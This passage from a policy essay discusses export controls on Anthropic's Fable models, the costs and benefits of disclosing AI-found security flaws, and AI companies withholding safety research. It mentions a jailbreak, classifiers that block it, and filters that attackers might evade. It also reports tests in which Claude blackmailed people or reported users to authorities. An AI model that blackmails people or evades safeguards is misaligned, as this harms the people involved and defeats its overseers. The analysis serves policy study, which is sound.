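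Anthropic had by then trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also said government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this of the old safeguards too, the case for the order looks weaker, but only Anthropic's account of their opinion is public. Commerce did not explain why it changed its mind, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

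Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would quickly tell them about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with them and with other companies on a voluntary security standard.

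Anthropic is drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do. Amazon's finding would score low on that criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. An agreed scale would let the government say in advance which scores would lead it to act, though the companies drafting it have an interest in making those scores hard to reach.

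Some of Anthropic's critics may blame it for the order because it had asked for strong government powers over AI. Days before, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, but he had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The order involved no public standard or published assessment. It came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it. Anthropic's position is consistent, but the episode illustrates a risk in asking for such powers, since officials can use them without the proposed safeguards.

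### GPT-5.6 and voluntary review

OpenAI also restricted a release. On 26 June Altman announced that, at the government's request, only selected partners approved by the administration would get GPT-5.6 Sol at first (Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it didn't believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

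A 2 June executive order had directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how he could make the next company cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that has seen Anthropic lose its best products for more than two weeks has a strong reason to volunteer, and HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review is.

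Reviewing models before release could still be a good idea. Officials who test a model early can find problems before hundreds of millions of people depend on it, and they can examine evidence the company would not want to publish. But when the government alone decides who gets a model first, it can favour companies that support it politically, and outsiders have no way to tell.

### Is access an export?

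When a customer abroad uses Fable, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic has exported anything. The table is based on the assumption that the weights themselves are controlled technology.

| What happens | Usual reading before June 2026 | Under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the weights to a data centre in Canada | Export | Licence required |
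| A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office in California works with the weights | Probably a deemed export | Licence required |
| A customer in Canada asks the model a question | Not an export | Licence required |
| A Canadian visitor in California asks the model a question | Not a deemed export | Licence required |

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

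*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, responds to a defence of the order that relies partly on distillation, the use of a model's answers to imitate it. Because of distillation, giving a Chinese lab access to a model might amount to handing over the technology. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can hardly read. Someone patient enough can work back from object code to source code, but the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would be strange to treat a model's answers more strictly because they might be used for distillation.

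A second defence is that Fable's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include hacking software, so the text might qualify if Fable wrote part of a cyberattack. This is a better argument for restricting dangerous answers than for restricting the whole model. The order also covered a French student who wanted help with an essay, and it didn't specify which controlled items Fable could help someone develop.

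BIS's past advice also counts against the order. In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has, but BIS itself had supported this bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

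The order was also much broader than the regulation it cited, which concerns Chinese and Russian military intelligence and is an odd basis for excluding British safety testers. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the evidence and to say whether other models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies.

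The government's argument is strong for employees who handle the weights but weak for ordinary users. A court could have settled the question after Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. But the company dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026).

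In a separate case in August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating the company a supply-chain risk and telling agencies to stop using its products. She wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Her ruling did not decide whether access to a model is an export, but it could help a company argue that such an order was retaliation.

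The November chip rule relies on BIS having a similar power over remote access, but to chips rather than models. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for all of the rule, since the Remote Access Security Act has not become law. If a data centre challenges the rule in court, the court's decision could also affect future orders about models. Congress also has before it the Cloud Security Act, introduced on 26 June, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Two senators have proposed a package that includes annual assessments of China's AI (Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes*). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

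Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that laws designed for things that cross borders are poorly suited to cases where only access to an ability crosses the border. A law written for hosted models could require the government to name the dangerous ability, compare the model with its competitors, and give the company a deadline to fix the problem. It could also let a judge review the secret evidence in private. None of this would require officials to publish a working jailbreak.

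### How to tell whether the controls work

An order like the one in June can help only if the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. The government could test this before acting by giving 30 security professionals a jailbroken copy of Fable and 30 others the best freely available models, then asking both groups to break into the same practice network. If 12 succeeded with Fable and 11 without it, blocking Fable would do little good. If the numbers were 25 and 11, the government would have a strong case for blocking it, and could publish the results without revealing the jailbreak.

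The shutdown is poor evidence of whether the order reduced attacks, because Fable had been public for only three days, so nobody knows how many attacks to expect in a normal month with it. It would help to know whether suspicious users moved to other models. If OpenAI and Google saw a jump in blocked hacking requests on 13 June, the order probably shifted attackers elsewhere more than it stopped them.

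Dated records could also show whether the order interrupted distillation. American agencies have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5, which Moonshot could have collected only between 9 and 12 June or after 1 July. If most of the exchanges took place before the shutdown, and Moonshot found no substitute, the order may have deprived it of useful data. If Moonshot collected everything it needed in July, the order only delayed it.

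Chip controls are easier to study, because they last longer and affect prices. If a Chinese company pays $4 an hour for a chip that costs an American company $2, the same budget buys half as much training. Researchers could also use the February 2027 deadline for data centres to compare Chinese developers that rent many chips abroad with those that mainly use chips made in China. If the first group fell from seven months behind the frontier to ten over the following year, while the second stayed at eight, that would be good evidence that the new rule had slowed the first group by about three months. This assumes that group hadn't also lost access to American models it had been distilling.

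## Does publishing a danger help attackers or defenders?

Export controls can keep a model away from foreign users, but the company that built it must still decide whether to publish the dangers it discovers. If it publishes a flaw in software that banks use, the banks can fix the flaw, but thieves can also exploit it. Who gains more depends on whether the thieves would have found the flaw anyway and how fast the banks can fix it.

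### What each side gains

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it soon after the argument over GPT-2, in which many AI researchers had borrowed ideas from computer security. Security researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. A University of Washington team used similar reasoning when it released Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this reasoning would apply to AI.

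Publishing a danger adds little for attackers who would have discovered it themselves or learned it from other attackers. A state may employ researchers able to discover it, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and fewer chips. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. If every researcher relied on it, nobody would hold anything back, so they want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. That is a good way to set a norm, but a company that knows its competitor will publish next week gains little by staying silent.

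Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe think publication helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A scientific insight is most useful to a strong team that had narrowly missed it, code helps less skilled attackers, and model weights help those who can't afford to train their own. Even defensive knowledge can help an attacker. Someone with a copy of a program that detects AI-written text can keep rewriting a message until the program no longer flags it.

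Defenders benefit from publication if they didn't already know about the danger, if a fix exists, and if they can spread it easily. The owner of a website, for example, can fix a flaw for every visitor at once. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and apartment buildings use, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would be even worse for defenders, because it wouldn't help them build better bunkers.

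Shevlane and Dafoe expected many AI dangers to resemble the locks more than the website. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can remove. Detection is an imperfect answer because checking for fake voices might mean monitoring everyone's calls. Grover's developers also found that after their detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

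Their argument needs some updating, because the owner of a closed model can block a reported jailbreak for all customers at once, just as a website's owner can fix a bug for all users. But software engineers can often remove a bug completely by changing a few lines of code, while an AI company usually has to retrain the model or add a filter, and a slightly different request may still get through.

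### A calculation

A simple calculation can illustrate the choice. Let *H* be the harm if attackers know about a flaw and nobody has fixed it. If the flaw stays secret, attackers find it on their own with probability *p*. If it is published, all attackers learn of it, but defenders fix a share *f* of the systems first.

1. Under secrecy, the expected harm is *pH*.
2. After publication, attackers can harm only the systems that still have the flaw, so the expected harm is (1 − *f*)*H*.
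3. Publication is better when 1 − *f* is less than *p*, which means that *p* + *f* is greater than 1.

With *p* = 0.3, secrecy has an expected harm of 0.3*H*. If defenders fix 90% of systems before publication, publishing lowers the expected harm to 0.1*H*, so the company should publish. If they fix only half, publishing raises it to 0.5*H*, so the company should wait.

Waiting to publish is useful only if somebody uses the time to fix the problem, which is the purpose of coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maintainers, they write a patch, users install it, and the finder then publishes the details. According to Anthropic, the software industry's convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner.

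Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw during the delay, and defenders fix 90% of systems by the end of it. The expected harm is then at most 0.05*H* + 0.95 × 0.1*H* = 0.145*H*, which is half the harm of telling nobody. Publishing on the first day, before anyone had a patch, would have risked all of *H*.

Nobody can privately warn millions of users about a flaw, and many users ignore an update until they know why it matters. Attackers can also often work out the flaw by comparing the patched software with the old version. If the maintainers could still get 90% of systems fixed without publishing anything, the expected harm would be only 0.3 × 0.1*H*, or 0.03*H*. But if they got only half fixed, it would be 0.15*H*, slightly worse than with coordinated disclosure. The case for publishing therefore depends on how many more people it persuades to act.

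Using a single value of *p* also ignores that some attackers are more likely than others to find the flaw. Suppose a rival state would find it with probability 0.8 and a criminal gang with probability 0.1, each could do the same harm *H*, and defenders would fix half of the systems before publication. Publication would cut the expected harm from the state from 0.8*H* to 0.5*H*, but raise the expected harm from the gang from 0.1*H* to 0.5*H*. A company that feared only the state should therefore publish. A capable rival is sometimes a reason for openness, because secrecy does little to stop an attacker who will probably find the flaw anyway.

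RAND's 2017 study of zero-days provides some evidence about *p*. After a year, outsiders had independently discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of flaws. If that rate stayed constant for 6.9 years, the average life of the flaws in the study, outsiders would find about a third of them. The study counted only discoveries that became public, so attackers may have found more. It also came before AI models that can search for flaws, and these models have probably raised *p*.

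### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of the public, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to find them before attackers had a similar model. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, according to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted twelve partners at the launch and about 150 more later, in over 15 countries. It also reported that the programme found over 10,000 serious flaws in its first month.

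Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and reported flaws privately to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that maintainers get time to issue a fix before the company makes the details public. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

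| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Projects affected** | 281 | 680 |
| **Flaws known to have a patch** | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

In May Anthropic gave three reasons, reproduced by longform.social, for the small number of patches. The 90 days were not over, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

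By November the deadline had passed for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 known patches were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. Some of the rest may have been fixed without an announcement, but the main problem is probably that projects received more reports than they could handle. Anthropic had sent each project seven or eight reports on average, and the busiest projects must have received many more.

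VulnCheck, a security company, compared the fixes with all of the about 26,000 findings in Anthropic's records. Five months into the project, 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8% had been fixed. The total seems to include many possible flaws that nobody had checked yet, so the results look worse than they do on the dashboard. Both counts suggest that Claude finds flaws much faster than people can check and repair them.

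In the calculation, *f* is close to zero for a flaw that has no patch, so publishing the details at the deadline mainly helps attackers, unless they already know them. The deadline is partly meant to pressure companies that ignore reports, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to write patches. Paying people to write them would do more good in those cases. Firefox is an easier case because its maker, Mozilla, has paid engineers and can send updates automatically. BISI reports that Mozilla patched several serious flaws Claude had found in the browser.

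A patched flaw remains dangerous until users install the patch. If half of users have installed it, *f* is 0.5 for that flaw. The 12% on Anthropic's dashboard measures an earlier step, so it is not a value for *f*.

Organisations outside the programme couldn't use Mythos Preview to check their own code. A hospital that relied on an old system written by a local contractor had to hope someone else would find the system's flaws. The hospital could benefit from patches to shared open-source software, as could a hospital in China, because anyone can download them. But Anthropic chose who got the model, and the programme also introduced the company's product to some very large customers.

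The programme also left out independent researchers who might have checked Anthropic's claims. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed odd, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could use the other models, so keeping Mythos from the public did little to reduce *p*, and the patches are even more urgent.

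Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. It could have shown the raw data to a few independent experts, including Schneier, under a nondisclosure agreement. This would have addressed his complaint without helping attackers.

### The cryptography discoveries of late 2026

Fixing encryption usually takes longer than fixing one program, because everyone who exchanges messages has to support the new method. Governments and companies are already replacing much of today's encryption, since a large enough quantum computer could break it, though nobody has yet built one that large. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers. The American standards agency, NIST, published replacement methods, called post-quantum cryptography, in 2024.

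In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed replacement for digital signatures that experts had studied for two years. Mythos needed 60 hours to improve on the best known attack, which Anthropic said effectively halved the strength of HAWK's key. HAWK's developer withdrew it the next day. Nobody relied on HAWK yet, so no systems needed repair. This is equivalent to *f* = 1 in the calculation, so publishing the attack was clearly right.

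On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, grid-like mathematical structures that underlie two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that is asymptotically faster than earlier attacks, meaning it is faster once the keys are large enough. For example, an attack that takes 1,000,000 × *n*² steps is asymptotically faster than one that takes *n*³ steps, but slower for every *n* below a million. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), Anthropic said its algorithm was still dramatically slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use.

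Here too, publishing was a good decision, because attackers gained nothing they could use and cryptographers learned that this family of methods might be weaker in the long run. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic had shown drafts to outside experts and the American government, and that it published computer-checked proofs. The independent Cryptography Incident Review Group called the computation needed for the attack "galactic", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The group still recommended moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer would break the old methods much more easily.

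The announcement went badly. An unexplained link had appeared days earlier and set off rumours that AI had broken the encryption used by banks. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had left it to people like him to reassure the public. One sentence saying that no system in use was affected would have calmed people without helping attackers.

On 2 December the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued a much more serious warning that AI companies had made discoveries that posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It urged operators of military and intelligence networks to upgrade faster. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". An American official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic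 had just published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

| | Anthropic's lattice papers | The discoveries behind the NSA's warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | The algorithm, the proofs, and Anthropic's view that the attack is impractical | That AI companies found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, and that officials see no immediate and widespread threat |
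| **Withheld** | The Claude models that found the results | The affected systems, the methods, and which companies found them |
| **Unknown to the public** | Whether later work will make the attack practical | How serious the weaknesses are, and whether a rival state has found them too |

*NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises newspaper reports that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and that a small, separate team would do any further work in close coordination with the agency. Two unnamed sources said that RSA-2048, which protects many websites and online bank accounts, was not broken. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. But Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on the record that the discovery was new and sound, affected other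 algorithms in use, and posed no immediate danger.

Withholding the method makes sense if many systems still depend on the weak algorithms. Intelligence agencies also collect encrypted messages they can't read yet and store them until they can, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes. A company can change how it encrypts future messages, but it can't re-encrypt a copy that a foreign agency has already stolen. For those stolen messages *f* stays at zero, so publication makes things worse until their contents no longer matter.

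The agencies tried to get defenders to act without giving attackers the method, and this may be working. The same week, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, moved its deadline for finishing the switch from 2029 to the end of 2027 and cited research accelerated by AI. But Cloudflare might have known more than the public did, so the NSA's statement may not have been the cause. A vague warning also has drawbacks, because administrators don't know which systems to replace first and attackers learn that there is something to find.

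Secrecy may not last long here either. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies expect cybercriminals and American adversaries to get similar AI capabilities. A state could also steal the method from OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which is reliably protected against state hackers. A pause in research at two companies would not prevent the theft or the spread of similar capabilities.

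The NSA could also use a weakness known only to itself and a few companies to read foreign messages. Its public call to upgrade is some evidence that this isn't its aim, because foreign governments can follow the same advice. The agency should still set a date for reviewing whether to publish the method. Without one, it could keep the method secret long after most systems were safe.

### A filter built on nuclear secrets

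In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The filter is a classifier meant to separate dangerous questions about making a weapon from harmless ones about topics such as power stations or cancer treatment. The agency's experts supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build the filter and test it on artificial conversations. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests and began using the filter on real conversations with Claude.

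The public can't inspect the list of warning signs, and Shevlane and Dafoe's factors support keeping it secret. The list could teach someone which questions matter most and how to phrase a request so that the filter misses it. Defenders can't fix a city's vulnerability to a nuclear bomb, so *f* is practically zero. Russia and China already know how to build these weapons and would learn little. People in the Goldilocks zone, such as engineers working for a government that has no bomb yet, would gain the most.

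But secrecy about the list also makes it hard to judge the filter. The 96% figure combines two kinds of error, missing dangerous questions and blocking harmless ones. Anthropic reported that, on the artificial conversations, the filter caught about 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and blocked none of the harmless ones. These results may be a poor guide to how the filter would perform against a person who spends weeks trying to get around it.

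Anthropic could publish the same two rates for real conversations without revealing any warning signs, though experts would first have to check a sample of those conversations for dangerous questions that the filter missed. Government scientists who had no part in building the filter, perhaps from Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, could try to get past it and publish their success rate. Anthropic also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar filters. Sharing the approach is useful as long as each company can get help from people with clearance to know the secrets.

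### Measuring *p* and *f*

Companies could estimate *p*, the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw, by checking how often separate searches find the same one. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI could each search the same 200 programs without seeing the other's results. If Anthropic found 1,000 flaws and OpenAI found 300 of those, *p* would be roughly 30% for an attacker with a model like OpenAI's. An auditor could compare the lists in confidence and publish only the percentage. If the percentage rose to 60% a year later, staying silent would be twice as risky.

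The useful record for estimating *f* is the share of systems that had the fix on the day of publication. Software makers that send automatic updates can measure this directly. Cloudflare already shows its customers how much of their traffic uses post-quantum encryption, so it could publish the overall share each month. If 95% of the relevant traffic had switched by 2028, the main reason left to hide the weak algorithms would be to protect recordings of older traffic.

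The records would also need to include later misuse. For each flaw, Anthropic could publish the dates of discovery, private warning, patch and publication, and security companies could add the date of the first known attack. Many attacks before publication would mean that secrecy had failed. A jump in attacks after publication would suggest that publishing had helped attackers, but it might also mean that people had only started looking for attacks then.

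A randomised trial would help separate these explanations. Anthropic could take 400 patched flaws of similar severity, publish details of half 45 days after the patch and the rest after 90, and count the attacks that used each group over the following year. If attackers broke into 3,000 systems through the flaws published early and 1,000 through the others, the longer delay would be worth keeping. If the numbers were about equal, the extra 45 days would have achieved little. The trial would have to exclude flaws that attackers were already using, because users need to know about those immediately.

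Nobody can count stolen messages this way, since a spy who decrypts an old recording leaves no trace on the victim's computer. The NSA and the companies could instead write down now what they found, which systems it affects and why they kept it secret. They could give sealed copies to a court or a congressional committee, with a date for opening them. Once the copies were opened, cryptographers could check whether the danger was as serious as the NSA claimed, and whether anyone else had published the same weakness in the meantime.

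## What safety research do companies hold back?

Much safety research contains nothing an attacker could use. A company might find a way to train a model not to deceive its users, or discover that a popular safety method doesn't work. Publishing such results would help other developers, but companies keep some of them private. Current and former employees have described unpublished safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody outside the companies knows how much there is.

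### Counting the published papers

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large online archive of research papers. They counted papers from the archive only if the first author worked at one of the three companies.

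Of the 80 papers found, 31 were about learning from human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about keeping models reliable when they receive unusual inputs, and 9 about testing for dangerous abilities. None dealt mainly with controlling an AI system that might be working against its developer, or with the dangers of several AI systems interacting.

A gap like this could mean that the companies had neglected the subject or were studying it privately. Delaney and colleagues couldn't count unpublished work, and left out results that companies shared in forms other than papers. The total also depends on the search method. A coding error made an earlier version of their study miss some relevant papers.

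The newest count by company, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), lists 969 papers for Google DeepMind, 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic, after adjusting for authorship. These figures cover all generative AI research, so they are a poor measure of safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers many more papers, 69,290 from ten major venues between 2020 and 2025, but it measures the share of safety research by year and venue rather than by company.

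Even a perfect count of published papers would not show how much safety research each company completed, which is the most important figure. Publishing 30 papers would make a company very open if it had completed 35 projects, but not if it had completed 300.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

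DeepMind blocked other papers completely. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main AI model, and papers that compared Gemini unfavourably with competitors' models. DeepMind also stopped some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems because it didn't want to appear hostile. That decision is hard to defend on safety grounds, since DeepMind could have warned the other company privately and published after the fix.

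DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The reply supports the claim that the rules became stricter, but not everything the scientists said about the motives for the change. The rules applied to research in general, so they don't show how many safety papers DeepMind delayed.

Google has since moved further towards products. In August 2026 it shifted control of its AI work from London to California, and Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, according to insider.gr's *Google*, which cites the Financial Times. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, also citing the Financial Times, reports that Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's prize-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Neither article says whether the 2025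 publication rules still apply.

The public learned about the rules from employees, so limits on what employees can say also limit what the public can learn. In October 2026 researchers at DeepMind in Britain protested against a contract clause that barred them from ever criticising Google. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and removed the lifetime restriction for new hires, but it left existing contracts unchanged (IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*). British law overrides such clauses when a worker reveals, for example, a danger to health or safety, but a researcher who complained that DeepMind had held back a useful paper might not be protected.

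### Harmless reasons and less harmless ones

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, combines public statements with private accounts from people at the companies. It uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety research for commercial gain. It also says that there are probably harmless reasons why most of the unpublished work hasn't been published.

One harmless reason companies leave some safety research unpublished is that writing a good paper takes time. A lead researcher at Anthropic said that staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. Much safety work is also routine engineering, such as adjusting a filter so that it blocks fewer innocent questions, and researchers may not think it worth a paper. But lack of time can't explain why a company would embargo a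 finished paper.

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold some results. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, while some work on robustness could teach attackers how to defeat a company's defences. The companies published almost twice as many papers on interpretability as on robustness, but they may have done more interpretability research. The risk of misuse usually justifies delaying a paper or leaving out details rather than withholding the work permanently. It is harder to decide whether to publish safety research that also makes models more capable, as RLHF did.

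Companies may also worry about what future models will learn from published research, because developers train models on text from the internet. The researcher Alex Turner calls one version of this risk "self-fulfilling misalignment". A model trained on many claims that AI systems deceive people may become more likely to deceive people. Turner doesn't think pessimists about AI should stop sharing their opinions, and he doubts their silence would make a difference among trillions of other words. Developers can also filter such text out of the training data.

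A more ordinary problem is contamination, where a model memorises the answers to published test questions. A model that could solve 60% of a 1,000-question safety test unaided will score about 68% if it has memorised 200 of the answers, and the developer will think it safer than it is. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but the company can still publish the method, the results and a few sample questions. The LessWrong post offers contamination as a possible justification but gives no example of a company withholding a paper because of it.

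There is better evidence that companies fear bad publicity. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to extinction risks. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. But Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research relevant to such risks, though he added that his experience might not be typical.

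Calvin French-Owen, who also worked at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that most of its safety work "isn't published". He and Gao could both be right, because French-Owen said most of the safety work he saw dealt with practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, while Gao was talking about the smaller field of extinction risks.

Anthropic's experience shows why a company might be nervous about publishing safety research. In 2025 it published tests in which Claude blackmailed people or reported users to the authorities, and a LessWrong commenter recalled many news articles vilifying Claude as a result. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had presented reporting users as a desirable feature, although Anthropic's document had described the behaviour as a concerning extreme. A company that tests only its own model gets all the bad press, even if its competitors' models behave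 the same way.

### What carmakers do with crash data

The best evidence about commercial motives comes from another industry, self-driving cars. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) investigated why companies developing these cars rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. In 2023 they interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations for 50 to 90 minutes each. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half for specialists in autonomous driving. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

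All the interviewees thought sharing would be useful. One complained that test cars from different companies kept collecting the same data around the San Francisco Bay Area. They also thought the usual objections were manageable. For example, companies already blurred faces to protect privacy and had ways to reduce the amount of data they stored.

What they mainly feared was giving away how their companies worked. According to the interviewees, a set of crash records can reveal four things:

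- what the company counts as dangerous
- how it builds and trains its models
- where its cars are likely to fail
- who might be legally responsible for an accident.

One engineer's team looked for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist hit by a car is likely to end up there. A competitor that saw the team's labels could copy the idea. Finding and labelling such events is also expensive, and one company had 600 to 700 people doing it. "The data is the new gold," one interviewee said, because whoever develops a solution first reaches the market first.

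Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, so they may have reached people unusually willing to talk. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common an attitude is, and the study covers only a Western viewpoint. But the interviewees had little reason to invent a selfish motive for their own industry.

Carmakers are an imperfect comparison for AI companies. Car buyers care about crashes, and regulators can keep an unsafe car off the road, so safety gives a carmaker a clearer advantage than it gives a chatbot company. AI researchers can also publish a safety method without revealing details of their systems. The closest equivalent to crash data is probably a company's log of conversations in which its safeguards failed, since the log shows what the company looks for and where its model is weak. Companies are therefore more likely to withhold these logs for commercial reasons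 than to withhold general methods.

### What withholding costs

If five companies each assign four people to the same problem for a year, together they use 20 person-years on something one team could have solved with four. Some of this repetition is useful, because independent teams can confirm a result or find a mistake in it. But they can do this better when they know about each other's work.

The greater danger is that a company releases a model that a competitor knew how to make safer. Suppose five companies have equal shares of the market, and one discovers a training method that prevents 80% of a certain kind of accident. If it keeps the method to itself, the total number of such accidents falls by only 16%, instead of the 80% it would fall by if all five used the method.

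Outside researchers also have to guess what the companies have already solved. They may repeat unpublished work, or ignore an important problem because they assume a company with more money is working on it. For instance, a charity deciding whether to fund research on controlling untrustworthy AI could learn from Delaney and colleagues that the three companies had published nothing specifically about it, but not whether they had worked on it privately.

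The LessWrong post also suggests a benefit of withholding safety research. If companies can't copy each other's methods, each needs its own safety team, which may understand the methods better and apply them more carefully. This benefit depends on careless companies hiring such teams.

### Competitors that share

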